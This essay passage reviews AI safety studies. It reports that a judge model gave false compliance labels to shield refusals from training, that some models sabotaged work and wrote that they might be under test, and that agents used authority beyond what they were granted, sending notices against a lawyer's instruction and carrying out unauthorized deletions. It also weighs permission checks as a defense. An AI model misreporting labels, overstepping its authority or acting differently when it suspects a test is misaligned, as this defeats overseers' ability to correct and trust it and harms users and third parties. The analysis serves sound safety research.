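The Claude models did worst when they had to judge another model's behavior. They read transcripts of a model refusing an instruction on ethical grounds, then labeled whether it had complied. The prompt said that developers would use any transcript labeled "non-compliant" to discourage such behavior in future models. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 86 percent of the time. When the prompt said instead that developers would discourage behavior labeled "compliant", its error rate on the same transcripts was 17 percent. Models from other companies gave the wrong label 1 to 14 percent of the time under the first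 prompt.

These rates don't rank the models by safety. Lynch and colleagues searched for failures and adjusted the scenarios against particular models, so a model with a low rate may fail in a scenario that nobody tried. All the transcripts in the labeling test came from a Claude model and concerned surveillance or AI welfare, subjects on which Claude models may have especially strong views. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of its 20 sabotage runs that the situation might be a test, so it might behave differently in real use.

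The labeling result still complicates the case for teaching models to reason about ethics. Such reasoning helped Claude refuse to blackmail, but in the labeling test, reasoning about consequences led the judge to give false labels. The study doesn't show that Anthropic's training caused this. A more precise definition of "non-compliant" cut Mythos Preview's wrong labels to 7 percent, but in most of the remaining cases it gave no valid label. Declining to give a label is at least honest, and Anthropic's constitution permits it.

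### Permissions that the text doesn't show

*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (Li and Zhao, 2026) argues that training can't make agents safe, however good the data. A model can learn to recognize a threatening message because the message's content makes it harmful. But a command to delete a user account may contain nothing harmful, and whether it is safe depends on whether the user gave the agent permission to delete accounts. The text the model reads may not include that information.

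They write the condition as

auth(a) ⊆ A,

where auth(a) is the authority that an action a uses, and A is the authority that the user granted. If A is missing from the input, they argue, training can only teach the model surface features that tend to go with forbidden actions. They cite tests in which leading models used no more authority than necessary in fewer than 15 percent of requests, partly because broad tools are often easier to call than narrow ones. In another case they cite, training a model to reject malicious instructions made it more likely to carry out an unauthorized deletion. They conclude that a separate program should check each action against a list of permissions before it takes effect.

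The core of this argument is sound. Suppose two companies give an agent the same tools and ask it to clean up old accounts. One allows it to delete them and the other allows it only to archive them, but neither states its rule in the prompt. A model that deletes the accounts is wrong at the second company, and it can't learn which company it is working for from any amount of training on the same inputs. The impossibility results for domain adaptation describe the same problem. The model could ask first, which would be safe at both companies, but in the tests Li and Zhao cite, models held back in fewer than 1.5 percent of cases.

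The best reply is that the text often does show the limits. In the sabotage scenario, the project lead had said the decision was final. In the startup scenario, a lawyer had written that the founder must not notify investors until she approved the figure, and some models sent the notice anyway. Other models had the same information and behaved much better, so what a model has learned clearly matters. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *CLAWSAFETY* that Claude Sonnet 4.6 never forwarded passwords or took destructive actions under attack, while GPT-5.1 did so in about 60 percent of the same cases. Li and Zhao themselves list as an open question how much authority a model can infer.

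A permission check would also miss some of the worst failures. The founder had given the agent access to his files and asked it to edit them, so the edits were authorized even though they harmed his investors. The model that labeled transcripts had permission to choose either label. A program could verify the label's format, but to detect that the label was false, it would have to judge the transcript correctly, which was the model's job.
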